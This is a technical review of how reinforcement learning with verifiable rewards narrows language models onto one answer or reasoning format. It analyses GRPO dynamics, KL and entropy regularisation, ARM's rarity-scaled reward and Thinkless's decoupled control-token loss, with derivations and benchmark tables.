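Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, begin with what a verifiable reward leaves undetermined. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that spreads its responses evenly over every correct answer. They call this objective indifference and prove that every policy that produces only correct answers is optimal. The reward therefore cannot decide between a varied policy and a collapsed one, and the mix that remains depends on how training proceeds. They describe the path to collapse in four steps:

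1. Sampling bias: in a group of K responses, an answer with probability p appears Kp times on average, so common correct answers supply more of the samples.
2. Amplification: GRPO gives every correct response in the group the same advantage, A⁺, so the total push towards an answer is proportional to the number of times it appears.
3. Divergence: the log-ratio between two correct answers grows by an average of ηA⁺K(p₁ − p₂) per update, where η is the effective learning rate. A wider gap produces faster growth.
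4. Loss below the sampling threshold: once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, most groups contain no example of it and it gets almost no direct reinforcement.

To check these steps, they trained a softmax policy with GRPO for 300 steps on 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate the other two in all five runs. Entropy among the correct outputs fell to about 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to one output making up roughly 96% of correct responses. With a milder starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the most common output still dominated in every run, and entropy was about 32% of its maximum.

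The log-ratio equation predicts no change when all outputs start with equal probabilities, yet all five runs that started this way collapsed. Three collapsed to the same output, and one collapsed to each of the others. Random differences in the first samples gave one output a small lead, and later updates amplified it. So one format can take over by chance even when all the formats are equally good and equally common at the start.

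In the third step, a wider gap speeds up the divergence only if accuracy has not risen enough to cancel the effect, because A⁺ shrinks as more of the group is correct.

The sampling threshold applies less strictly to formats than to solutions, because a format can appear in responses to many questions, while the model can sample a particular solution only when it sees that problem. A format with a 2% share appears in only 15% of groups of eight (1 − 0.98⁸). But Lochab and colleagues used 64 questions per batch with eight responses each in their language-model experiments, so a format with a 2% share on every question would appear about ten times per batch. Those responses update parameters that the model also uses for other questions.

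An unsampled answer can become more probable early in training, so Lochab and colleagues' claim that its probability "can only decrease" is too strong. Suppose a common correct answer has probability 0.30, a wrong answer 0.68 and a rare correct answer 0.02, and a group contains the common correct answer twice, the wrong answer six times and the rare answer not at all. With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers the wrong answer's probability so much that the rare answer's rises from 0.020 to about 0.022. The common correct answer's probability grows faster, from 15 times the rare answer's to about 21 times.

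### Selection and reinforcement

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar diagnosis in a different way. In its theoretical model, a program samples N responses from the starting model, gives a reward of 1 to the correct responses it finds, and leaves every other response at 0. The policy then moves to the best trade-off between this estimated reward and a KL penalty. Gai and colleagues identify two biases in the resulting policy.

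Selection bias affects which correct responses are reinforced. A correct response with probability p appears among N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight samples, a response with probability 0.30 has a 94% chance of appearing, while one with probability 0.02 has a 15% chance. A correct response that the program misses receives no reward.

Reinforcement bias concerns how much probability each correct response gains. If the program finds every correct response, each one gains in proportion to its starting probability, so the ratios between them stay the same. For example, if probabilities of 30% and 2% both grow by 40%, they reach 42% and 2.8%, and the ratio is still 15 to 1. Gai and colleagues treat reinforcement bias as a second cause of collapse, but in this model it widens only the absolute gap between correct responses, and only selection can change their ratios.

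Their experiments are compatible with a loss of solutions that were rare from the start. In one comparison, GRPO beat the starting model by 9.5 points at pass@1 and still led by 0.7 points at pass@2,048, but it was 3.8 points behind at pass@8,192. Correct solutions to problems that need thousands of attempts are very rare, so sampling is most likely to miss them. The comparison does not track individual solutions, so it cannot separate the effects of selection from those of the feedback loop.

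### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimiser. In a summary near the end of their paper, they write more cautiously that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse". The figures below, which are calculated from their equation and do not come from experiments, support the more cautious claim.

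Take two correct answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and one wrong answer with probability w. Let Z = p₁ + p₂, so that w = 1 − Z. The average reward is Z, and both correct answers have the advantage 1 − Z, which equals w. Their log-ratio therefore changes at the rate w(p₁ − p₂). As errors vanish, so does the force that separates the correct answers. Dividing by the rate at which log w changes gives

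$$\frac{d\log(p_1/p_2)}{d\log w} = -\frac{p_1-p_2}{Z^2+p_1^2+p_2^2}$$

Suppose the two correct answers start at 60% and 30%, with errors at 10%. When errors have fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct answers has risen from 2:1 to about 4:1. When errors have fallen to 0.1%, the ratio is about 10:1, but this second stage takes about nine times as much training as the first. The ratio grows without limit, but collapse is complete only after infinite training, so a run of ordinary length can stop with both answers still in regular use.

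The growth of the lead also depends on the number of different wrong answers. If errors are spread evenly over m wrong answers, the term Z² becomes Z²/m, and the lead grows more for the same reduction in errors. With very many wrong answers, the ratio in the example reaches about 17 to 1 when errors fall to 1%. This case may be closer to a mathematics problem, which a model can get wrong in many ways.

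GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, which speeds up the late stage of training. This does not change the relation between errors and the leading format's lead, because all advantages on a question are scaled by the same factor. In finite groups, the training signal also disappears as errors become rare. At an error rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no wrong answer and therefore provide no signal.

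The type of update also matters. A natural-gradient update measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of the change in its logits. For a softmax choice, this removes the factor p_i, so each logit changes at the rate a_i and the log-ratio changes at the rate r_i − r_j. If the rewards are equal, the ratio therefore stays the same, and in the example with three formats, the long chain of thought gains on code from the beginning. Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that log-ratios change linearly with the difference in reward, which is true of natural-gradient updates but not of the ordinary updates in their theorem.

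Language-model training matches neither rule exactly, because the same parameters produce responses to every prompt and common optimisers rescale the gradient for each parameter. The small models show that a feedback loop can cause collapse among equally good outcomes even when exploration does not fail, but they don't show how strong the loop is in a full-size model.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

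Sinha and colleagues also say that their equation holds with a KL penalty as long as the objective is still expected reward. Adding the penalty changes the objective, however, and the new one has a single optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use a known formula for it:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

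Here π_ref is the reference model, R the reward and β the KL coefficient. The ratio between two responses at the optimum depends on their ratio in the reference model and on their difference in reward:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every action the reference model can take keeps some probability. But that probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model but differ by 0.1 in reward. With a common KL coefficient of 0.001, the better response ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

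How strongly the optimum favours one format depends on what the policy can change. Suppose two formats have equal shares in the reference model and accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, and β is 0.01. If the policy can choose the format but can't change the accuracy within each one, the average rewards differ by 0.1. The optimum favours the more accurate format by a factor of e^(0.1/β) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

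If the policy can instead adjust the probability of every response, each correct response gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰ over each wrong one, so practically only correct responses remain in both formats. The correct responses were split between the two formats in the ratio 0.8 to 0.7, so the formats end with shares of about 53% and 47%. This is almost no collapse, although the same objective produces almost total collapse in the previous case.

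Applied to the earlier example with three formats, the two calculations even disagree about which format comes out on top:

| | Code | Long chain of thought | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Optimum if only the format can change | 0.03% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Optimum if every response can change | 75% | 14% | 11% |

A real model lies between these cases. It can change format by changing its choice at one or a few tokens, but it may be unable to answer a hard question correctly in every format. Early in training, before accuracy within each format has improved much, it is closer to the format-only case. If training later raised the accuracies to 0.95 and 0.94 and could not raise them further, the format-only optimum with equal reference shares would favor the more accurate format by only about 2.7 to 1.

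Equal rewards give a clearer test of whether the objective or the learning process causes collapse. When two correct responses earn the same reward, the reward term in the formula for their ratio is zero, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that the optimum therefore never promotes a rare correct answer over a common one, and they describe collapse as a natural consequence of solving the problem correctly. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also lists equal verifiable rewards among the settings that tend to concentrate the optimum in one region. That can happen only if the reference model already strongly favours one of the correct answers, because the optimum only preserves an existing imbalance.

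In their own experiment, training narrowed the output more than this optimum implies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each, and tried several KL coefficients and random seeds. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum could explain a strong preference for 1 if the starting model already strongly preferred it, but not the runs that settled on 2. Amplified sampling noise can explain those runs, as it did in Lochab and colleagues' runs from an even start.

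These results separate two kinds of format collapse. In the first, the model cannot improve accuracy within each format and the KL penalty is weak, so the optimal policy uses the most accurate format almost exclusively, and better optimisation would only reach it sooner. The objective does not explain the second, in which a less accurate format that began with a similar share comes to dominate, or the dominant format differs between runs. The likelier causes are the factor p_i in the updates and chance in the samples. Both kinds can occur in one run, and the final shares alone are not enough to tell them apart.

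### Why entropy bonuses may not protect formats

Entropy bonuses are a common response to collapse, but an ordinary bonus encourages the policy to spread probability over all outputs, including wrong ones. In Lochab and colleagues' model with 20 outputs, the bonus kept the three correct outputs balanced but also moved probability to the 17 wrong ones, and a stronger bonus moved more. Groups in which every response is correct make this worse, because their advantages are zero and only the bonus pushes the policy, towards correct and wrong outputs alike.

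In a language model, the entropy bonus had a small and erratic benefit. Lochab and colleagues tried four bonus coefficients on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best one raised average pass@64 from 81.85% to 82.04%. The smallest coefficient raised the score on the AMC competition problems by 4.8 points but lowered it on the harder AIME problems by 10 points, which is three problems out of thirty. They also measured the fraction of mathematical expressions in each correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. It averaged 0.154 with the bonus and 0.182 with plain GRPO, so the bonus did not make correct solutions more varied.

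Gai and colleagues found that the effect depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. They counted the distinct correct solutions to 200 problems from each of four tasks and measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 |
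|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in more than the number of solutions. The pattern makes sense, though, because extra variety can help only if there are several correct solutions to find. It also suggests that a bonus tuned on one task may do harm on another.

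Formats pose an additional problem for bonuses that act on tokens. The entropy of a whole response is the entropy of the format choice plus the average entropy of the responses within each format. If the shares of two formats change from equal to 99% and 1%, the format choice loses about 0.64 nats (the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms). A 1,000-token response can offset that loss with less than 0.001 nats of extra entropy per token, for example through slightly more varied wording. A model can therefore keep its token-level entropy high while it uses one format almost all the time. Lochab and colleagues make the same point about final solutions.

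A bonus on the entropy of whole responses can even favour one format, because longer formats have more possible wordings. Similarly, in the grid with 35 paths to one end point and 7 to the other, a policy that maximised the entropy of its paths would use all 42 equally often and so reach the first end point 83% of the time. The bonus would add to that end point's advantage instead of correcting it.

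Applying the bonus directly to the choice of format would avoid the problem of wording, but the result would still depend on the bonus's strength. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus alone, the optimal probability of an outcome is proportional to exp(R/η), where η is now the bonus coefficient. If two formats had fixed accuracies 0.1 apart, a coefficient of 0.001, the best of those Lochab and colleagues tried, would again make the more accurate format more than 10⁴³ times as likely. A coefficient of 0.1 would reduce the ratio to about 2.7 to 1, but the model would then also keep regularly using formats that are much less accurate.

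## ARM: four reasoning formats and a reward scaled by rarity

Unlike an entropy bonus, a rarity factor that multiplies the reward gives no credit to wrong outputs, because a reward of 0 stays 0. *ARM* (Wu, Xie et al., 2025) applied such a factor to whole formats. Its Adaptive Reasoning Model (ARM) can respond in four formats: a direct answer, a short chain of thought, code or a long chain of thought. The aim was to save tokens, since reasoning models often write hundreds of them on questions that need about ten. ARM kept all four formats in use and wrote about a third fewer tokens than a model trained with plain GRPO, but was slightly less accurate.

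### Cold start and collapse

The cold start used 10,800 questions from AQuA-Rat, a set of algebra word problems, each with a solution in all four formats. The data set already contained the direct answers and short chains of thought. GPT-4o wrote the code solutions and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long chains of thought, and Wu and colleagues discarded solutions that reached a wrong answer. The code solutions include the program's output as text, so the model learns to predict what a program would return without running it. On average, a direct answer took 11 tokens, a short chain of thought 100, a code solution 245 and a long chain of thought 1,151.

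Each format has its own opening and closing markers, so a program can count the formats exactly. In preliminary tests without a cold start, models confused the formats, for example by putting a short chain of thought between the markers for a long one.

The cold start taught the model the four formats but not when to use each one. On easy questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave direct answers 36% of the time, short chains of thought 25%, code 27% and long chains of thought 12%. The shares were almost the same on harder questions, where direct answers often fail. The model's average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 60.4% to 53.0% after the cold start.

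Reinforcement learning then used 19,800 new questions: 4,900 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonsenseQA, 7,400 questions from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH. The model sampled eight responses per question and received a verifiable reward. The KL coefficient was 0.001, the value that did little to preserve variety in *Echo Chamber*. Training made nine passes through the data in batches of 1,024 questions, or about 170 steps.

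Plain GRPO converged on long chains of thought in about ten steps. The trained 7-billion-parameter model used them for every question in the evaluation, easy or hard. This format had been the least common after the cold start, so its higher accuracy must have outweighed the larger updates that common formats receive. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, defines format collapse as overreliance on the most accurate format. However, the 8× run in *Echo Chamber* shows that a less accurate format can also become dominant.

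The model also used long reasoning on easy questions, and accuracy does not explain why. When evaluators forced the finished ARM model to use one format on CommonsenseQA, it was right 84.1% of the time with direct answers and 84.0% with long chains of thought. The verifiable reward does not depend on length, so long reasoning on an easy question is not penalized. The same parameters control the choice of format on every question, so a tendency learned on MATH can carry over to CommonsenseQA. In the arithmetic problems of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, there was a reason to keep both strategies.

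Long reasoning can also introduce errors. One question was where a maid empties a trash can, and the options included a motel and an alley. The GRPO model discussed every option at length and chose the alley. ARM correctly chose the motel in a two-sentence response, on the grounds that a maid works in one.

### The scaling factor

Wu and colleagues call their modified algorithm Ada-GRPO. It multiplies the reward of each response by

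$$\alpha(t) = \frac{G}{F}\left[\frac{F}{G} + 0.5\left(1-\frac{F}{G}\right)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

where G is the group size, F the number of responses in the group that use the same format, t the current training step and T the last one. F includes wrong responses as well as correct ones. Multiplying out the brackets gives a simpler form:

$$\alpha(t) = 1 + 0.5\left(\frac{G}{F}-1\right)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

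The cosine term falls from 2 at the start of training to 0 at the end, so the factor falls from G/F to 1. In a group of eight it takes these values:

| Responses in the format | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ada-GRPO then computes advantages from the scaled rewards in the usual way. The scaling factor depends only on how common a format is, so it does not reward a format for being short. *ARM2* (2025), a successor for text and images, adds response length to the calculation.

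### Two groups of eight

Suppose that at the first step a group contains seven long chains of thought and one short one, all correct. Plain GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. Ada-GRPO scales the reward to 8/7, or about 1.14, for each long response and to 8 for the short one. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 2.27, so each long response gets an advantage of about −0.38 and the short one gets about +2.65. Plain GRPO would assign the same advantages if only the short response were correct.

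In a second group, six responses are long, five of them correct, and two are direct, one of them correct. The scaled rewards are 8/6 for each correct long response, 8/2 for the correct direct response and 0 for the two wrong ones. They add up to 10.67, so the mean is 1.33, the same as the scaled reward of a correct long response. The five correct long responses therefore get an advantage of exactly zero. If the same mix of responses came up later in training, the advantages would be different:

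| Response | Start | Halfway | End, as in plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct (5) | 0 | +0.17 | +0.58 |
| Direct, correct (1) | +2.31 | +1.97 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, either format (2) | −1.15 | −1.41 | −1.73 |

### When a correct answer loses probability

Both groups follow a general rule, which is a calculation from the formula and not a result that Wu and colleagues report. Let format f have share s_f in the group and accuracy a_f among its responses there. At the start of training, a correct response in that format has a scaled reward of 1/s_f. Averaged over the whole group, the format contributes s_f × a_f × 1/s_f, which is just a_f. The mean scaled reward is therefore the sum of the accuracies of the formats present:

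$$\bar r' = \sum_f a_f$$

A correct answer gets a negative advantage when its format's share s_f is greater than 1 divided by this sum. In the first group, the accuracies add up to 2, so the limit is 50%, and the long format's share of 87.5% is above it. In the second, they add up to 5/6 + 1/2 = 4/3, so the limit is 75%, which is exactly the long format's share, and its correct answers get an advantage of zero. If all four formats are present and always right, answers in any format with a share above 25% get a negative advantage.

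The rule also gives the shares at which the pressure stops. Adding up a format's advantages before the division by the standard deviation, and dividing by the group size, gives the net push on that format:

$$s_f\left(\frac{a_f}{s_f} - \sum_k a_k\right) = a_f - s_f\sum_k a_k$$

The push is zero when s_f equals a_f divided by the sum of the accuracies, so the shares balance when they are proportional to accuracy. A format grows when its share is below that value and shrinks when its share is above it. Under plain GRPO, the corresponding push is the share times the advantage, s_f(a_f − ā), where ā is the group's average accuracy. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing the reward by an outcome's probability, which leads to the same balance.

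This explains how a scaling factor that ignores a question's difficulty can produce a model that adapts to it. When every format answers a question correctly, training pushes the model towards using all four equally, and three of them use far fewer tokens than a long chain of thought. When only long chains of thought succeed, training pushes the model towards using them alone.

The calculation assumes that a format can make up any share of a group, but in a group of eight the smallest share above zero is one eighth. If a format's balanced share is lower than that, its share will fall on average whenever it appears alongside the others. A format that doesn't appear in the group gets no direct help, as under plain GRPO.

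With groups of two, Ada-GRPO would not push correct answers towards a balance of formats. Two correct responses each get a scaled reward of 2 if their formats differ and 1 if they match, so their advantages are zero either way. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this is part of a wider problem. When a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, subtracting the group mean changes the objective, because a response can gain an advantage by lowering the rewards of the others. Of the rewards they analysed, the closest to G/F splits one unit of credit among the responses that earn it. On that reward, GRPO reached 61% of the best possible result with groups of two, but 100% with groups of four and eight. Groups of eight may therefore be enough for Ada-GRPO, although its factor also counts wrong responses.

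Penalising correct answers is a flaw in some settings, such as theorem proving, where Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, found that combined rewards could give valid proofs a negative advantage. Their method determines the sign of the advantage from correctness alone and uses the other rewards only to set its size. In ARM, this would protect correct long answers but would probably weaken the pressure against a dominant format, which comes partly from giving correct answers negative advantages.

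### Why the factor decays

Balancing the formats can lower average accuracy. If two formats are right 90% and 60% of the time, the full factor balances them at 60% and 40% of responses, for an average accuracy of 78%. Using only the better format would give 90%. Wu and colleagues added the decay for this reason, so that rarity influences the shares early in training but accuracy determines them later.

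Let w stand for 0.5(1 + cos(πt/T)), which falls from 1 to 0. The net push on a format is then a weighted average of the two pushes above:

$$(1-w)\,s_f(a_f-\bar a) + w\left(a_f - s_f\sum_k a_k\right)$$

With accuracies fixed at 90% and 60%, the balanced share of the better format rises from 60% at the start to 65% halfway through training. It reaches 84% after about four fifths of the steps and 98% after 94%. The rarity term therefore decays slowly enough to cover the period in which plain GRPO collapsed, and at step 10 of 170 it still has more than 99% of its initial weight.

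In groups where every answer is correct, however, the decay has no effect until the last step. The differences between the scaled rewards shrink, but the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion, so dividing by it gives the same advantages. By the formula, the first worked group would still produce advantages of −0.38 and +2.65 after 90% of the training. Pressure towards equal shares therefore continues on easy questions, where it does little harm to accuracy and saves tokens.

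Wu and colleagues tested the decay by training a second model without it and measuring accuracy on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and MATH every 25 steps. Accuracy fluctuated less with the decay in the middle and later stages of training, which supports its use to stabilise training. But they reported only accuracy for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the decay changed the final mix of formats. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar design, with a diversity bonus that fades during training, for agents that can reason with or without written text.

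### Accuracy and token use

Wu and colleagues compared GRPO and Ada-GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using the same cold start and settings. The seven benchmarks were easy (CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA), medium (GSM8K, MATH, the word problems of SVAMP and the symbolic tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH) or hard (the AIME 2025 competition). The table shows average accuracy in per cent for a single answer and for a majority vote over eight, and average tokens per answer in the single-answer test.

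| Model | Single, GRPO | Single, ARM | Majority, GRPO | Majority, ARM | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 66.5 | 64.4 | 69.0 | 68.2 | 1,136 | 756 |
| 7B | 73.2 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 1,173 | 766 |
| 14B | 77.0 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 1,304 | 853 |

Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of less than 1 point, which is true of the majority vote. For a single answer, which is what most users receive, the loss is between 1.2 and 2.1 points. ARM gains more from voting than the GRPO models do, perhaps because answers in different formats are less likely to share the same mistake. It also starts from lower accuracy, so it has more room to improve.

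Some individual losses are larger. With majority voting, the 14-billion-parameter ARM scored 72.1% on BBH, 4.9 points below GRPO's 77.0%, and was 2.4 points behind on OpenBookQA. Neither benchmark was part of the training data. On MATH, which was, the 7-billion-parameter ARM had a single-answer accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 79.4% for GRPO, but it was 3 points ahead on CommonsenseQA. The 14-billion-parameter model's 3.3-point gain on AIME with majority voting equals one problem out of thirty.

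In the majority-vote test, ARM used 31% to 34% fewer tokens on average, and 71% to 74% fewer on CommonsenseQA. AIME lowers the average saving because its answers are by far the longest and ARM did not shorten them much. Without AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model used 58% fewer tokens for single answers.

Training was also about twice as fast, because most training time goes into generating responses and Ada-GRPO roughly halved their average length. Accuracy on the training questions was lower than GRPO's at first, while the model was still using less suitable formats, but it ended at a similar level.

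ARM also used fewer tokens on other benchmarks and with another model family. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter ARM scored 73.8% against GRPO's 72.9% and used 65% fewer tokens. On the main set of GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it scored 0.2 points lower and used 44% fewer tokens. With Llama 3.2 3B, majority-vote scores were lower by 0.5 points or less on three benchmarks. Token use fell by 54% on CommonsenseQA but only 16% on GSM8K, where the Llama model sometimes repeated itself.

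Wu and colleagues also compared ARM with L1, a method that trains a model to keep to a token budget set by the user. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and L1's budgets matched ARM's average token use. ARM averaged 72.4% accuracy for a single answer, and L1 averaged 70.2%. More than half of this lead comes from AIME, where ARM solved three more problems but used 37% more tokens than L1. On the other six benchmarks, ARM averaged 77.8% and L1 76.9%, so ARM's advantage at equal token use is small. ARM is also more practical in that users don't need to choose a budget in advance.

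### What happens when the format is fixed

A user can make ARM use a particular format by supplying that format's opening marker. ARM also has a consensus mode, which tries the three shorter formats first and uses a long chain of thought only if their answers disagree. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's single-answer accuracy in per cent, with averages over all seven benchmarks.

| Format | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | AIME 2025 | Average | Average tokens |
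|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 86.1 | 89.2 | 73.9 | 61.4 | 16.7 | 72.0 | 766 |
| Direct answer | 84.1 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 44.7 | 0 | 46.2 | 13 |
| Short chain of thought | 81.3 | 85.0 | 70.9 | 49.7 | 10.0 | 65.9 | 428 |
| Code | 84.4 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 57.9 | 10.0 | 67.5 | 497 |
| Long chain of thought | 84.0 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 66.9 | 20.0 | 74.5 | 1,047 |
| Consensus | 85.8 | 92.9 | 78.4 | 66.4 | 20.0 | 75.2 | 1,856 |

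When ARM used long chains of thought on every question, it scored 1.3 points higher than the GRPO model and used fewer tokens. Training on four formats therefore did not damage its long reasoning. Wu and colleagues also found at least one word such as "wait" or "verify" in 95.0% of ARM's long answers to AIME problems and 93.8% of the GRPO model's. ARM's lower overall accuracy comes from the choice of format, which lowers its score by 2.5 points and its token use by 27% compared with always reasoning at length.

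ARM's long chains of thought are also shorter than the GRPO model's on easier questions, which accounts for much of the total saving:

| Tokens per answer, 7B | GRPO | ARM, long format only | ARM, own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 491 | 259 | 136 |
| GSM8K | 739 | 426 | 305 |
| MATH | 1,410 | 1,220 | 889 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,196 | 4,130 | 3,253 |

On CommonsenseQA, about two thirds of the reduction from 491 to 136 tokens occurred even when ARM used only long chains of thought. Wu and colleagues attribute the reduction to the choice of format and don't discuss the shortening of the long chains themselves. Ada-GRPO may keep long answers to easy questions from growing, since it often gives them negative advantages when a shorter format also succeeds. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

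The accuracies with a fixed format also provide a check on the balance rule. The next table compares the format shares predicted from them for the full factor with the shares the trained model used, in per cent. The predictions use each format's average accuracy at each level of difficulty.

| | Direct answer | Short chain of thought | Code | Long chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, predicted | 25 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
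| Easy, actual | 19 | 22 | 22 | 38 |
| Medium, predicted | 15 | 27 | 28 | 31 |
| Medium, actual | 1 | 28 | 30 | 41 |
| Hard, predicted | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Hard, actual | 0 | 20 | 23 | 57 |

The rule matches the actual shares fairly closely, given that it ignores the decay and the division by the standard deviation. Long chains of thought have a larger share than the rule predicts, as expected once the decay had shifted the emphasis to accuracy. The hard row is based on only thirty problems.

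Direct answers are the main exception. ARM never used them on mathematical questions, although they were right about 23% of the time on GSM8K and MATH. The rule gives them a balanced share of 8% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, which is less than one response in eight. They would therefore tend to become less common whenever they appeared in a group with the other three formats, even at the start of training. Losing them did little harm here, but the same limit would apply to a rare format that was the only one to solve a few problems.

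ARM also matches formats to questions within a benchmark to some extent. The accuracies with a fixed format imply that choosing formats at random on CommonsenseQA, in the proportions ARM used on easy questions, would score about 83.5%. ARM scored 86.1%. But its most common format on easy questions was still long chains of thought, so it is far from always using the shortest adequate format. Direct answers alone would have scored 2 points lower on CommonsenseQA, using 10 tokens instead of 136.

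### Ablations and competing explanations

Removing a format at inference shows how much the trained model depends on it. ARM used 29% more tokens on CommonsenseQA without direct answers and 26% more on GSM8K without short chains of thought, but accuracy barely changed in either case. Without long chains of thought, its accuracy on AIME fell from 16.7% to 8.3%. This suggests that the short formats mainly save tokens, while the long one helps solve difficult problems. Running the programs with an interpreter, instead of having the model predict their output, raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

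The training questions matter as well as the scaling factor. Wu and colleagues trained another ARM model only on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, which mostly require long reasoning. This model used long chains of thought for 79% of CommonsenseQA questions and 83% of OpenBookQA questions. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 78.6%, compared with 86.1% for the standard ARM model. The balance rule predicts this kind of result, because a format that never earns a reward in training cannot benefit from being rare. Rarity scaling can therefore keep several formats only if the training data include questions on which each format succeeds.

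The main comparison is good evidence that Ada-GRPO prevents the collapse that GRPO produces in this setting, since only the reward calculation differs. It is weaker evidence that rarity is the right thing to reward. Once long chains of thought dominate, the rare formats are all short, so a bonus for brevity might have preserved them too. The comparison with L1 doesn't settle this, because L1 controls length without training the model on separate formats. Wu and colleagues also didn't test a stronger KL penalty, which preserved some prose answers in one of the *Echo Chamber* models.

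The cold start also used different teachers for different formats, which makes the formats harder to compare. Part of the long format's advantage may come from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote its examples, rather than from its length.

In other models, the rare formats can be the longer ones. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), an image model trained without a diversity reward collapsed to direct answers, and a bonus for brevity would have made that collapse worse.

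## Models that choose whether to think: collapse at the first token

Many reasoning models, which developers call hybrid reasoning models, have two formats, thinking and non-thinking, and the first token of a response determines which one follows. If training makes one of these tokens very unlikely, the model almost never uses that format, even though it still could if a user inserted the token by hand.

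### One control token against thousands of others

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) studied this kind of collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each question, the cold start paired a long response from DeepSeek-R1 with a short one from a small mathematics model. Each response began with a control token for either thinking or a short answer. The pairing made the two formats about equally likely before reinforcement learning.

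The reward was 1 for a correct short response, 1 − γ for a correct long one and −1 for a wrong answer in either format, with γ between 0 and 1. The advantage was the reward minus the group mean, not divided by the standard deviation.

GRPO averages its loss over the tokens of each response. A response with one control token and T further tokens therefore gives the control token a weight of 1/(T + 1). Fang and colleagues identify two imbalances that follow from this. The control token has very little weight compared with the rest of the response, and the token that opens a long response has less weight than the token that opens a short one. Their remedy, Decoupled GRPO (DeGRPO), gives the control token a fixed weight α and averages over the other tokens separately:

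$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\alpha\, L_{i,0} + \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} L_{i,t}\right)$$

Here L with the subscript 0 is GRPO's clipped term for the control token, and the other L terms belong to the response tokens. A KL penalty applies as before. With α at 1/1000, the control token has these weights:

| | Short response, 500 tokens | Long response, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
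| DeGRPO | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

DeGRPO halves the weight for the short response and multiplies the weight for the long one by five. At this setting, the control token still counts for only a thousandth as much as the rest of the response, so DeGRPO mainly corrects the difference between the formats.

DeGRPO reweights the loss by a factor α that is the same whether a format has a share of 1% or 99%. Ada-GRPO instead multiplies the reward by a factor that grows as the format becomes rarer. DeGRPO's preference for short answers, γ, is also fixed, so it still favours them after they become dominant.

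### Why a swing to short responses is hard to reverse

Under plain GRPO, the number of long responses fell below 10 out of 1,024 per update within 120 updates. The model gave short responses to easy and hard questions alike. Fang and colleagues attribute this collapse to the slower updates to the thinking token.

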